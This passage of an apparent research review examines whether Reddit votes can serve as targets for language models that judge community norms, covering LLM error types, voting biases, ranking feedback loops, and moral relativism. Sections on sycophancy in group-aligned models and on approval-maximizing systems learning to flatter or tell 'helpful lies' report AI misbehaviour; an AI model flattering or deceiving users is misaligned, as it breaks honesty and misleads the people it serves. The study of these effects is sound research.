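Other models err in the opposite direction. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had language models sort 120 management articles into four quality tiers of equal size. Claude Opus 4.6 put nearly all of them in the second-highest tier, and Kimi K2.5 put too many in the upper tiers. Developers who only need a ranking can avoid this problem by asking for comparisons or scores, but that doesn't help a moderator who acts on every "LOW" label.

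To find out what went wrong in VASTU, the researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and its explanations for them. They found six types of error:

- **Profanity:** GPT-4o penalized swearing even when it attacked nobody and the community didn't mind it.
- **Brevity:** It treated short or obvious replies as low effort, although members often upvote them.
- **Local norms:** It failed to recognize jargon and inside jokes, especially in gaming subreddits.
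- **Missing context:** It called replies unclear when they depended on an earlier comment.
- **Humour:** It took jokes and sarcasm literally or dismissed them.
- **Evidence:** It demanded too much evidence in some communities and too little in others. In r/AskHistorians, for instance, it accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

The armour joke could trigger several of these errors at once because it is short, depends on the question above it, and makes sense only to readers who know the game. But the researchers read only the model's mistakes and give no counts, so the list doesn't show how common each error is. The model's explanations may also differ from what drove its answers.

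Adding the parent comment to the input improved every model. Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.66 with the subreddit's name and description, then to 0.71 with the parent comment as well. The parent comment therefore added about five times as much as the subreddit information, which makes sense because jokes often depend on what they reply to.

Better descriptions of a community may improve predictions only up to a point. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 kinds of judgment, from upvotes on jokes to prizes for academic papers. For each, they compared a model trained directly on the judgments with one given only each text's scores on written criteria. The model given only scores fell furthest behind on community votes, and the gap tended to grow with the number of judges.

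This fits the VASTU results, since a model can learn from examples what nobody has put into words. Spangher and colleagues searched for criteria automatically and estimated how much undiscovered criteria would add, so their result depends on that estimate. They don't claim that unstated knowledge is impossible to express.

### Recognizing a community without knowing its preferences

VASTU covers only 15 large subreddits, compared with 6,919 in CommunityBench, which Lin and Wei published in January 2026. One of CommunityBench's four tasks is to pick the reply that members liked best. Lin and Wei tested models including GPT-4o, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on all four tasks without training them on the communities.

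| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Pick the reply that members liked best, usually from about four | 40% correct (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Predict how approval was divided among the replies | About 58% of pairs in the right order (Grok-4) |
| Identify the community from a question, the replies and their shares of approval | 84% correct (GPT-4o) |
| Write a reply in the community's style | DeepSeek-R1, according to three other language models |

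The 84% is weak evidence that GPT-4o knows community norms, despite the large gap between it and the 40%. When Lin and Wei removed the information about which replies members preferred, GPT-4o still identified about 78% of the communities, keeping 92% of its accuracy. It could do this from the subject alone, since a question about Defence levels points to r/2007scape even if the model doesn't know which answers players like.

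DeepSeek-R1's results depended heavily on the task. It wrote the most convincing replies but picked the preferred reply only 32% of the time and identified only 29% of communities. Lin and Wei attribute its difficulty identifying communities to a conflict between deep reasoning and rigid classification. A simpler possibility is that their limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) cut off some of its reasoning before it could answer.

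R1 also came closest to the true split of approval among the replies by one measure of distance, but it identified the most popular reply only 10% of the time. This could happen if it gave all the replies nearly equal shares. Such a prediction is rarely very far from the truth, but it doesn't help a platform choose between replies.

### Small communities and individual people

Lin and Wei take the lower accuracy in subreddits with few subscribers as evidence that models have learned less about niche communities, which probably appear less often in their training data.

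But some of the drop may occur because the votes that determine the correct answers are less reliable in small communities. Suppose 60% of members prefer one reply to another. If nine members vote, that reply wins 73% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority's preference would be marked wrong 27% of the time. With 101 voters, it would be marked wrong only 2% of the time. Comparing small and large communities with the same number of votes per question would show how much of the drop remains.

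Lin and Wei also tested whether training on a community's preferences helps a model predict individuals' answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on community preferences and gave it questions from SocioBench, a collection of social survey answers. It predicted people's answers better than the original model did when prompted with each person's demographic details. This is promising for community targets, since votes are easier to collect from a community than from one person.

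The comparison doesn't show that the community labels were responsible for the improvement. The fine-tuned model had seen thousands of real opinions that the original had not, and any training on opinions might help. A fairer test would be to train a second model on the same data with the labels removed or shuffled. For questions about social inequality, looking up past statements by people with the same demographics also worked better than community training.

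### Have newer models improved?

VASTU and CommunityBench mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. The closest evidence about late-2026 models comes from *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 model configurations, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. None scored above 54% accuracy on the questions about personal and community preferences, although the best scored 81% overall.

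Of the 1,800 questions in that category, 400 came from CommunityBench and 1,000 from the Reddit data that Kumar and colleagues collected for ComPO. The original ComPO data consist of pairs, so random guessing would get half of those right. Guessing on the whole category would probably score around 40%, so the best model was well above chance but far from reliable. Duan and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models with reasoning turned off and tested no Claude or Gemini models, so these results may understate what current systems can do.

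More reasoning might not help much. In VASTU, asking models to reason step by step gave no consistent gain. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) tested seven models available by October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on predicting which sentences readers would highlight. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 0.016 higher than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in average precision (a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1), and more reasoning did not raise its score. This task also involves guessing what other people will value, though the readers were a general crowd rather than a community.

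Telling newer models the community's name has uneven effects. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, asked two Gemini models to write reactions to Covid-19 news for 207 subreddits, then checked whether each reaction matched the tone of any of the top real comments. When the models were given the subreddit's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate rose from 36% to 42%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 41% to 40%.

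The name did make both models better at predicting which communities were generally more positive or negative. They seemed to learn a community's usual mood but not which stories would change it. Wen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in 95 subreddits and got worse in 75. With only about 11 posts per subreddit, one changed reaction moves a subreddit's match rate by 9 percentage points, so many of these gains and losses may be due to chance.

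None of these tests compares a late-2026 model with one trained on the community's own votes, so the gap VASTU found between prompting and training may have narrowed. An easy way to check would be to run the newest models on VASTU's comments and ask for probabilities instead of labels.

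## Do votes show what the members of a community value?

Most of the community models described so far learned from votes, so they can reflect a community's values only as well as its votes do. Treating a comment's high score in r/AskHistorians as a sign that the community values comments like it assumes that the score depends on the comment rather than on luck or timing, that the voters are typical members, and that people upvote what they want more of. Each assumption is sometimes wrong. Random errors do limited harm because a model averages over thousands of comments. Errors that always favour the same kind of comment are worse because the model will learn that preference as if it were one of the community's values.

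### Early comments get more votes

The armour joke takes ten seconds to write, while a sourced answer might take three hours, so the joke can be posted much earlier. Suppose the r/AskHistorians moderators are asleep and nobody removes the joke, so 1,000 readers see it but only 200 see the answer. If 3% of them upvote the joke and 10% upvote the answer, the joke gets 30 upvotes and the answer gets 20. Readers were more than three times as likely to upvote the answer if they saw it, but a model trained on the vote totals learns to score the joke higher.

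Ranking by score makes votes a less reliable measure of what members value. Glenski and Weninger (2016) explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, even under posts with thousands, so many late comments had almost no readers. They also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which ranking posts by popularity led to very inconsistent results because small early differences grew. Random order produced the least biased ratings, though it may bore readers with uninteresting posts.

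Researchers can correct for some of this by training only on pairs of comments where the later one scored higher, as Kumar and colleagues did for ComPO.

### One vote can change the final score

Voters can also see how others have voted. To test whether this affects their own votes, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, added fake votes to comments on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave each comment a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither, so the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

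*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that a single fake upvote on a comment made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final score by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no clear effect on final scores, because some readers added more downvotes while others corrected them with upvotes. The fake votes led more people to vote, and they also changed how favourably the same groups of users voted.

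Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit in 2013 and 2014, with different results.

| | News site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Effect of one upvote on the final score | +25% | +11% | No clear effect |
| Effect of one downvote on the final score | No clear effect | −5% | −37% |

Reddit's ranking may explain why downvotes did lasting harm there. Comments on the news site were not ordered by score, so readers still saw a comment with a fake downvote and could correct its score. On Reddit, a downvote could push a new comment down the page, where fewer people would see it. The random downvotes, not the quality of the comments, caused the 37% drop, probably through both lower visibility and readers' tendency to follow earlier votes.

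Because the fake votes fell equally on good and bad comments, they would mostly add noise to a model's training data. Real early votes are less random because they come from people who watch for new posts, which gives those people more influence on the score than those who arrive later. On the news site, fake upvotes led to more upvotes for comments on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on stories about economics, IT, fun or general news.

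Votes that influence one another also contain less information than their number suggests. If every pair of votes on a comment has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* votes are worth only

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 votes are worth about 17, and no number of votes is ever worth more than 20.

We can't learn much about whether people follow the crowd by asking them. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on their votes. But *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) describes controlled experiments in which some participants voted for the leading candidate even though they preferred another, while others stuck to their preference.

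These habits may also differ between communities. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) estimated how strongly voters responded to an answer's position and to earlier votes in each of 120 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. If members of two communities like the same answers, but members of one rarely scroll past the first few, their votes will differ because of scrolling, and a local model will treat that as a difference in values.

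### Whose votes are they?

A small share of users casts most of the votes, as in the data behind Cura. Gerard and Volkova point out that people who only read and people who have left add no votes, although a model trained on the votes may affect them too. If historians leave r/AskHistorians because they are tired of jokes, the remaining votes will make jokes look more popular.

Outsiders can vote as well. Reddit shows users posts from many subreddits on one front page, so a reader can upvote the armour joke without knowing that r/AskHistorians has rules. Votes are anonymous, so researchers can't simply remove the votes of people who never take part in the subreddit.

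Net scores also hide disagreement. A mildly popular comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one that split the community, with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes. Reddit removed the separate totals from its site in 2014, so researchers who collect only scores can't tell these comments apart.

Some votes are dishonest, and fake ones were easy to cast, at least in 2013. Glenski and Weninger's program voted about 129,000 times in five months, and their periodic checks found that Reddit was neither blocking nor ignoring its votes. They note that the program avoided the most common signs of vote spam, such as targeting one subreddit. A group that wanted to change a community target would have to target one subreddit, but it would need far fewer votes. In a small subreddit where ten points puts a comment in the top 5%, a handful of accounts could create false examples of what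 members like.

### Does an upvote mean that members want more?

Even an honest vote by a typical member can be misleading. A historian can laugh at the armour joke, upvote it, and still support the rule against jokes, because the vote is about one comment and the rule is about what the subreddit should be like. If every reader upvotes every joke they enjoy, jokes may take over a community whose members came for serious answers.

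Other signals of acceptance are even weaker evidence of what members value. Gerard and Volkova used replies and retweets on Twitter, but people also reply to posts they object to. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance should not count as endorsement or consent, since moderators, the platform's design and the most active members affect which posts survive.

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, note that some moderators of communities that value expertise, such as r/AskHistorians, don't consider upvotes a reliable sign of quality. Lambert and colleagues add that these moderators aren't denying that upvotes show what a community likes. This is a fair reason to treat votes as evidence of taste, but a weaker one for using them as the target for a model that decides what members should see, because people can like something and still think it belongs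 elsewhere.

### The case for votes

Goyal and colleagues defend upvotes as a proxy for what communities value. Every subreddit has them, they work the same way everywhere, and any user can give them for free. Reddit's paid awards were much rarer and depended on who was willing to spend money. Moderators also use upvotes to encourage behaviour they want to see.

The values GPT-4o found in upvoted comments also include most of those in two earlier taxonomies, one based on a survey of members by Weld and colleagues and the other on a survey of moderators by Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2024). This overlap is reassuring, but low-scoring comments might have matched the taxonomies just as well.

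In the moderators' survey, the quality moderators most often wanted to encourage was prosocial behaviour. But Goyal and colleagues found that supportive, polite and agreeable language went with lower votes in about half of the subreddits they studied, which suggests that votes don't fully reflect a community's values. Moderators may want something that voters don't reward, or they may mean useful help, which a politeness score can easily miss.

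Votes are probably better evidence when the result is lopsided. Gerard and Volkova's method, which ranks replies higher if they are similar to those a community has already accepted, matched the voters' choice more often when one reply had many times more upvotes than the other (a rank correlation of 0.48). A close result may reflect a real division or a lucky early vote, so training only on clear wins should remove some of the noise. But it also removes many of the cases where members disagree, which makes the community look more united than it is.

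### Do upvotes change what people post?

If upvotes encourage people to post better things, they help create a community's norms as well as record them. Lambert and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 million posts from 100 subreddits in 2020. They compared authors who had a post in the top quarter of scores with similar authors whose post was in the bottom half, and followed both groups for two weeks.

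| Change in later posts, relative to similar authors | Size | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | +57.1% | 0.14 |
| Posts per day | +2.2% | 0.04 |
| Removals by moderators per day | −2.6% | −0.02 |
| Difference in content from the successful post | +0.3% | 0.01 |

Cohen's *d* compares the size of an effect with how much people vary, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. If the changes follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.14 means that an author with a hit improved more than a similar author without one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 57% increase is therefore small relative to the variation among authors. The effects on posting and removals were tiny on average, though larger for people who were new to Reddit.

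The way the researchers chose authors could also produce much of the increase in scores. They included only authors who had posted in the previous two weeks without a hit. Some of these were good writers who had been unlucky, and they were more likely than the others to get the next hit. Suppose that half of the authors get a hit with 50% of their posts and the other half with 10%, and that each has just posted once without a hit. Among those whose next post is a hit, 74% are the better writers, compared with 24% of those whose next post fails. The first group will then get a hit with 39% of later posts and the second with 19%, even if upvotes have no effect on anyone. Matching authors on their earlier scores reduces this problem, but can't remove it when the sample excludes everyone with a recent hit.

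The last row is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people repeat what earns them votes, because authors' posts became slightly less similar to a hit after they had one. But *The Language of Approval* cites a study by Gurjar and colleagues in which people whose posts suddenly went viral posted more often and made their content more like the viral post. Perhaps going viral changes what people write, but a post in the top quarter is too ordinary a success to do so.

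### What happens when a model trained on votes ranks the feed?

A model trained on votes can change the votes that later models learn from. Suppose members like jokes and explanations equally and upvote 10% of whichever they see. By chance, jokes start with 55% of the views, so they also get 55% of the votes. The model learns that jokes do slightly better and moves them up the page, where they get more views. If the ranking exaggerates differences, so that each type's views are proportional to the square of its votes, the jokes' next share of views is

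$$v_{\text{next}} = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + (1-v)^2},$$

where *v* is their current share.

| Round of training | Jokes' share of views and votes | Members who upvote a joke they see | Members who upvote an explanation they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 69% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 96% | 10% | 10% |

After four rounds, the community appears to love jokes, though nobody's taste has changed. A real ranking might exaggerate the accidental lead less, but even one that gave posts views in exact proportion to their votes would keep jokes at 55% forever instead of correcting it.

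The false result can then become true as the membership changes. Writers of explanations get few readers and stop posting, members who wanted explanations leave, and newcomers who like jokes replace them. The votes now reflect the members' taste because the model has affected who stayed and who joined. Gerard and Volkova warn that using their method across a platform could entrench dominant norms and hide disagreement in much the same way.

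A platform can weaken the loop by training on votes per view, which would be 10% for both types in every round. It can also show a small share of comments in random order and learn only from those. Both remedies need data that platforms rarely share with outside researchers, and random order makes the page a little worse for readers.

*The Language of Approval* argues that predicting which posts will do well could bring good ones to readers before many votes arrive. The success of a good post by an unknown author would then depend less on who happened to be online. This works only if the model has learned what readers like about a post, rather than which posts usually get seen.

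### Who speaks for a divided community?

Even votes that perfectly reflected each member's views would not settle what a community values if its members disagree, as members of the same subreddit often do. One option is to train the model to give the most common answer. If 60% of members want jokes deleted, the model always recommends deletion, and its output does not show that 40% disagree.

The loss grows with the number of questions. Suppose a community votes 60 to 40 on each of ten unrelated questions. Only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of members agree on all ten with a model that always gives the majority's answer, even though the model seems to describe a typical member.

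The model can instead reproduce the distribution and report that 60% favour deletion. This keeps the minority visible, but it doesn't tell a moderator what to do, and deleting a random 60% of jokes would satisfy neither side. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one answer can be useful when a system has to act, as long as developers don't confuse that answer with the range of opinion behind it. Moderators who see the distribution might notice that a weekly joke thread would suit almost everyone. They would have no reason to look for such a compromise if they saw only the majority's answer.

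Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested what happens to models trained on a group's most common answers. Using Pew Research Center surveys, they adapted four small open models to 13 American demographic groups, such as Republicans, women and people with low incomes. They adapted each model to each group in three ways, making 156 adapted models: a prompt that named the group, ordinary fine-tuning on the group's most common answers, and DPO based on the same answers.

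DPO worked best, but its gains were limited. On questions where groups differed, it raised the rate at which models chose their own group's most common answer from 29% to 41%, while the prompt raised it to just 30%. Some groups also gained more than others from the same amount of training. Democrats started ahead of Republicans, and the gap roughly doubled.

Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In one test, the models replied to people on r/AmITheAsshole whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. In others, users challenged correct answers or suggested false ones. Adapting a model to a group had mixed effects on sycophancy. Models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed the poster less than before, while most of those trained on Democrats' answers affirmed the poster more. Some models became more sycophantic on one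 measure and less on another, and these changes could cancel out in an average. Nine of the 52 DPO models changed little on average despite a large shift on at least one measure.

The word "sycophancy" may be too strong for some of these results. A model trained on one group's views about family duty may judge a family quarrel differently because it has learned those views, without trying to please anyone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that some differences between groups may be due to chance because they trained each model only once. Still, the study gives developers a good reason to test more than how well a local model matches local opinion. Training a model on r/2007scape's votes, for example, might make it more or less likely to correct a player's mistake.

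### Communities people join and categories they are put in

The prompts in this study changed the models' behaviour but barely improved their match with the group. Naming a group can therefore change a model's output even when the model contains little information about what the group's members think. Zhao and colleagues cite other work, including *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), in which prompting a model to take on a persona produced stereotypes. The results can also depend heavily on how the prompt describes the group.

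Training data can also hide differences within a group. Zhao and colleagues wanted groups large enough to have a clear most common answer, so they combined divorced, separated and widowed people and left out people who leaned towards neither party. Their training method then treated every minority opinion within a group as a wrong answer.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic labels are most useful for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it. Opinions within a group can vary a lot, so a label is a much less reliable guide to what any one member thinks.

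The case for predicting norms is stronger for a community that people choose to join than for a demographic group. Somebody who posts in r/AskHistorians has at least had the chance to read its rules and can leave if they dislike them. Saying that its members don't want jokes describes a practice they keep up together, while saying that women don't like jokes attributes an opinion to billions of people who never agreed on such a norm.

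But people may join a community without fully accepting its norms. Someone with a rare illness may put up with the norms of the only support group available because they would otherwise have nobody to talk to. Demographic labels are still useful within such a group for checking whether a model trained on everyone's votes works much worse for some members, such as younger ones.

### What else could show a community's values?

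Every alternative to votes costs more or leaves out different people.

| Evidence | Main cost | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Almost nothing | People who only read, and people who have left |
| Surveys | Recruiting enough members, and repeating the survey as norms change | People who ignore surveys, and people who have left |
| Written rules | Little to collect, but moderators have to write and update them | Members who don't moderate |
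| Examples chosen by moderators | Moderators' time | Members who disagree with the moderators |
| Deliberation | Many hours of members' time | People without the time or confidence to argue |
| Elected curators | Elections, and continuing work for the curators | Members who don't vote, and those whose candidates lose |

Researchers can use surveys to ask members directly what they want more of and to measure disagreement, but running surveys in every community is expensive. For their first survey, Weld and colleagues recruited people mainly by buying advertisements on Reddit, according to a summary by Brigham Young University. They collected just over two responses per subreddit, which was enough to build a list of values but far too few to describe any one community. *The Language of Approval* warns that surveys may record what people aspire to rather than what they do. This can be an advantage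 when choosing a target for a model, because someone who says they want careful answers but upvotes jokes may prefer a feed based on what they said.

Written rules are easy to collect, but they mainly cover what moderators forbid. They can also change behaviour. *The Language of Approval* describes an experiment by J. Nathan Matias in which displaying the rules at the top of r/science discussions raised first-time commenters' compliance by about 8 percentage points and newcomers' participation by about 70%. If a community's votes increasingly depart from its rules, reminding people of the rules may work better than training a model on the votes or the rules.

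Moderators can also choose examples of what they want. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a tool that adds positive feedback to the queue where Reddit moderators already review posts. A few hundred such examples could train a model to distinguish comments that readers enjoyed from those that moderators want newcomers to imitate.

Deliberation lets members explain their reasons and find a compromise before a decision is made. It is too slow for judging individual comments, but it could settle a lasting question such as whether to allow jokes. It doesn't guarantee that a group will hear its minorities. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research showing that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook what only a few members know.

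Chen and colleagues also studied elected curators, using Wikipedia's elections for administrators. Editors discuss each candidate for about a week, voting publicly and giving written reasons. Across 198,275 votes in 4,003 elections from 2003 to 2013, later voters gave less substantial reasons, often just agreeing with earlier ones. This seems to be partly because little was left to add. A voter's place in the order no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for how much others had already written. A large majority may therefore reflect less independent scrutiny than it appears to.

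Even so, elections with thinner reasons did not produce worse administrators, judged by how active they were, how long they stayed and whether Wikipedia removed them for misconduct. The researchers measured the reasons using word lists and have not yet checked the results against human judgments. They also measured whether administrators did the job, not whether they shared the members' taste. For a system like Cura, which predicts what chosen curators would approve, an election would at least let members decide who the curators are.

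## When should a shared standard override what a community rewards?

Suppose a model perfectly predicts what the members of r/2007scape would approve of, without the distortions in vote counts. The players upvote a comment that gives the home address of someone they suspect of cheating. The model correctly scores the comment highly, because members approve of it. A platform that ranks comments by this score will show the address to more people.

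The model correctly predicts what the community rewards, so the mistake must lie in how the platform uses that prediction. Voting data is evidence of what members reward, but however much of it there is, concluding that the system should promote those things takes another premise. The main candidates are moral relativism, a community's right to govern itself, and doubt that anyone else's standard is better.

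### Does moral relativism support a community target?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes the observation that societies disagree deeply about morality from the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's standards. The observation alone does not imply anything about what a platform should do. Most philosophical arguments are about the relativist claim.

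Gilbert Harman (1978) defends a version of moral relativism in *What Is Moral Relativism?* On one view he describes, "wrong" works like "tall". George can be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison. Harman does not count every difference in duties between places as relativism. Drivers should keep left in England and right in France, but the same principle (drive on the side that law and custom require) explains both duties.

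The armour joke is like the driving case. Someone who believes in a single true morality can accept the principle "follow the reasonable rules of the forum you are in", which forbids the joke in r/AskHistorians and allows it in r/2007scape. So using community norms as the target for jokes and thank-yous doesn't require relativism.

The home address case is harder to defend. Defending it would require a principle such as "if a group approves of something, it is right for that group". Harman discusses a closely related principle and finds it not very plausible. He also doubts that it is a form of relativism, since it looks like a moral rule that applies to everybody.

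In *Interlude*, a 1972 chapter, Bernard Williams makes a similar objection to the popular argument for tolerance. Its premise is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and its conclusion is that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another's values. But the "wrong" in the conclusion applies to every society, which the premise rules out. At most, the premise could support the claim that non-interference is right for our society, and that claim may be false.

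Williams adds that having no business being somewhere doesn't settle what to do there. A burglar who finds the homeowner trying to murder somebody is trespassing, but he may still be right to step in. Similarly, a platform that usually has no business judging RuneScape players' taste may still be right to take down the address. Williams doesn't deny that societies have often interfered ignorantly and brutally, but he argues that the case against interfering has to be a moral argument like any other.

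The philosopher David Wong has tried to show that relativism can still support tolerance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he once proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, some justifications will appeal to values that the other group has no reason to share, so the principle rules out more interference than it otherwise would.

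Wong's principle works quite well for subreddits. Historians couldn't justify banning the armour joke from r/2007scape, because their reason is a concern for scholarship, which players don't need to share in a forum about a game. But a platform could probably justify removing the address, because the players wouldn't want strangers to publish theirs. The principle still needs a defence, though. Wong took it from Immanuel Kant, who rejected relativism.

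Wong's later view, pluralistic relativism, is one of the most developed forms of relativism, and it contains something like a shared minimum. It accepts more than one true morality but sets universal limits that each must meet. On this view, morality serves to help people cooperate and flourish, and because people are partly selfish, any adequate morality must include some form of returning good for good. Within the limits, groups can rank values such as individual rights and the common good differently.

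The view also fits societies better than subreddits. A review of Wong's book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people often belong to several groups whose values conflict, and that a group's norms carry little authority if coercion produced them. Its example is a few Confucian families in a mostly individualistic society, who belong to both that society and the Confucian tradition. Almost every Reddit user is in a similar position, since someone who posts as a player can still be a historian and a citizen.

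### Self-government and doubt

A community may have the right to make its own decisions even if it sometimes makes bad ones. This is a better argument for a community target than relativism, because it lets a critic say that r/AskHistorians is too strict about jokes and still leave the rule to its members and moderators.

But the argument applies best when a decision mostly affects members, when they have a real say in it, and when those who dislike it can leave. The person whose address is in the comment may not be a member. Leaving is easy for a player in r/2007scape but not for a patient in the only support group for a rare illness. LaCroix describes a related problem in predictive policing, where the people a system affects most have the least opportunity to correct it.

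Self-government also doesn't, by itself, justify using a community's norms as a model's target. It is mainly a reason not to interfere with the community, and ranking a comment first goes further than that. A platform could leave a comment up without recommending it, or recommend it without training an assistant to write more like it. Each step makes the platform or developer more responsible for the result, so each needs a stronger justification than the one before.

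Doubt is the most modest of the three premises. The people who write a general standard may be wrong, so perhaps they should defer to the community. But the community may be wrong too, and the cost of a mistake matters as much as its probability. Suppose *p* is the chance that overriding a community is right in some case, *H* is the harm this would prevent, and *C* is the cost of overriding wrongly. Overriding is better on average when

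$$pH > (1 - p)C.$$

If a platform is 95% sure that a comment publishing someone's address is wrong, it should remove the comment unless a mistaken removal would be more than 19 times as bad as leaving a harmful comment up. If it is only 50% sure that jokes spoil a discussion, and thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, it has no reason to overrule a community that rewards them. Doubt is therefore a good reason to keep a shared standard short and limited to serious harms, but not to go without one.

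### Thin and thick morality

The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a way to think about what such a standard could contain. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls watching marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He understood the signs at once and could have joined the march, although he knew little about how Czechs would design a health service or a school system. The marchers wanted an end to lies and arbitrary arrests, a demand people almost anywhere can recognize.

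Walzer calls this shared part of morality thin and the full morality of a particular society thick. He argues that people grow up with a thick morality and find, usually in a crisis, that parts of it overlap with other people's, rather than starting with a thin one and adding local detail. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral relativism* attributes a related idea to his earlier *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), that general values get their meaning through specific practices. For example, honesty in r/AskHistorians includes citing sources properly, while in r/2007scape it is more about not cheating other players in a trade. Members of both would recognize a scam as dishonest.

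On this account, the prosociality score is a strange choice for a universal standard. Thanks, compliments and a polite tone are thick norms, because groups differ in what they consider polite and how much politeness they want. A ban on threats or on publishing addresses is much thinner, because it depends less on the group. Someone can therefore support a shared minimum and still reject a single score for ranking everything above it.

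In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for evidence of shared morality in anthropologists' records of 60 societies. They searched for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 cases where the records showed such a judgment, and it was positive in 961 of them. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and about as often in one region of the world as in another.

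This agreement is impressive, but it is about what is good rather than what nobody may do. Members of a hate community also help their group, act in ways they consider brave and defer to their leaders. The records don't show how a society chooses when two of the values conflict, and Wong thinks much moral disagreement is about such choices. Supporters of rival theories also point out that the list omits rules about purity, food and sex. If a subreddit's approval doesn't make something right, neither does the approval of 60 societies, although wide agreement does make it less likely that a rule merely reflects one group's taste.

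### Putting the minimum first

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that developers should not align AI to people's aggregated preferences at all. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" and would adapt a system to different groups only above it. Under their proposal, the system should be as competent as possible at solving people's actual problems while staying accurate, honest and lawful. It can't relax these limits to become more competent, and it should refuse if no answer satisfies all of them.

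A system that maximizes approval will learn to flatter people, and one that maximizes good outcomes will learn to tell them helpful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Making honesty a strict limit, rather than one goal among several, rules out both.

Kazeev and Phan argue that, above the shared minimum standard, a system should adapt its language and manners to its users and can follow local priorities on issues such as individualism versus collectivism, where no outside test shows that one side is right. They object to treating "bribery is fine here" as a legitimate local view. As evidence that such views are common, they cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections was widespread, and fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe was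 never justifiable.

Only the bribery figure is good evidence of approval. People can report that favouritism is widespread because they resent it, so the figure about jobs shows a descriptive norm but not necessarily an injunctive one. This supports Kazeev and Phan's conclusion in a different way, because a model trained on what people do might learn to help with favouritism that most of them want to end.

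They expect the objection that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are themselves Western values. They reply that each can be tested by something other than popularity. For instance, facts can show that a claim is false however many people believe it. They admit that choosing to rely on such tests also comes from a tradition.

The floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would not exclude an insult in an online community that is sincere and lawful and makes no factual claim. Kazeev and Phan mention that safety limits on lawful but harmful output would remain, but a forum would need those limits most. A shared minimum for communities therefore needs rules about harm to people, such as bans on threats, harassment and publishing private information.

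Applying even the most minimal rules takes some knowledge of the community. The armour joke is literally false, since medieval soldiers did not have Defence levels. A crude accuracy check would reject it, although nobody in r/2007scape would read it as a historical claim.

### Who sets the minimum, and whom does it misjudge?

The people who write the rules and build the detectors make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled as toxic or acceptable. Tweets with features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, were more likely to be labelled toxic. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same pattern and were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets.

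Part of the problem was missing context. Annotators were less likely to find a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research on a similar failure, in which platforms treated posts as hate speech when members of minorities described racism they had experienced and quoted the language people had used against them.

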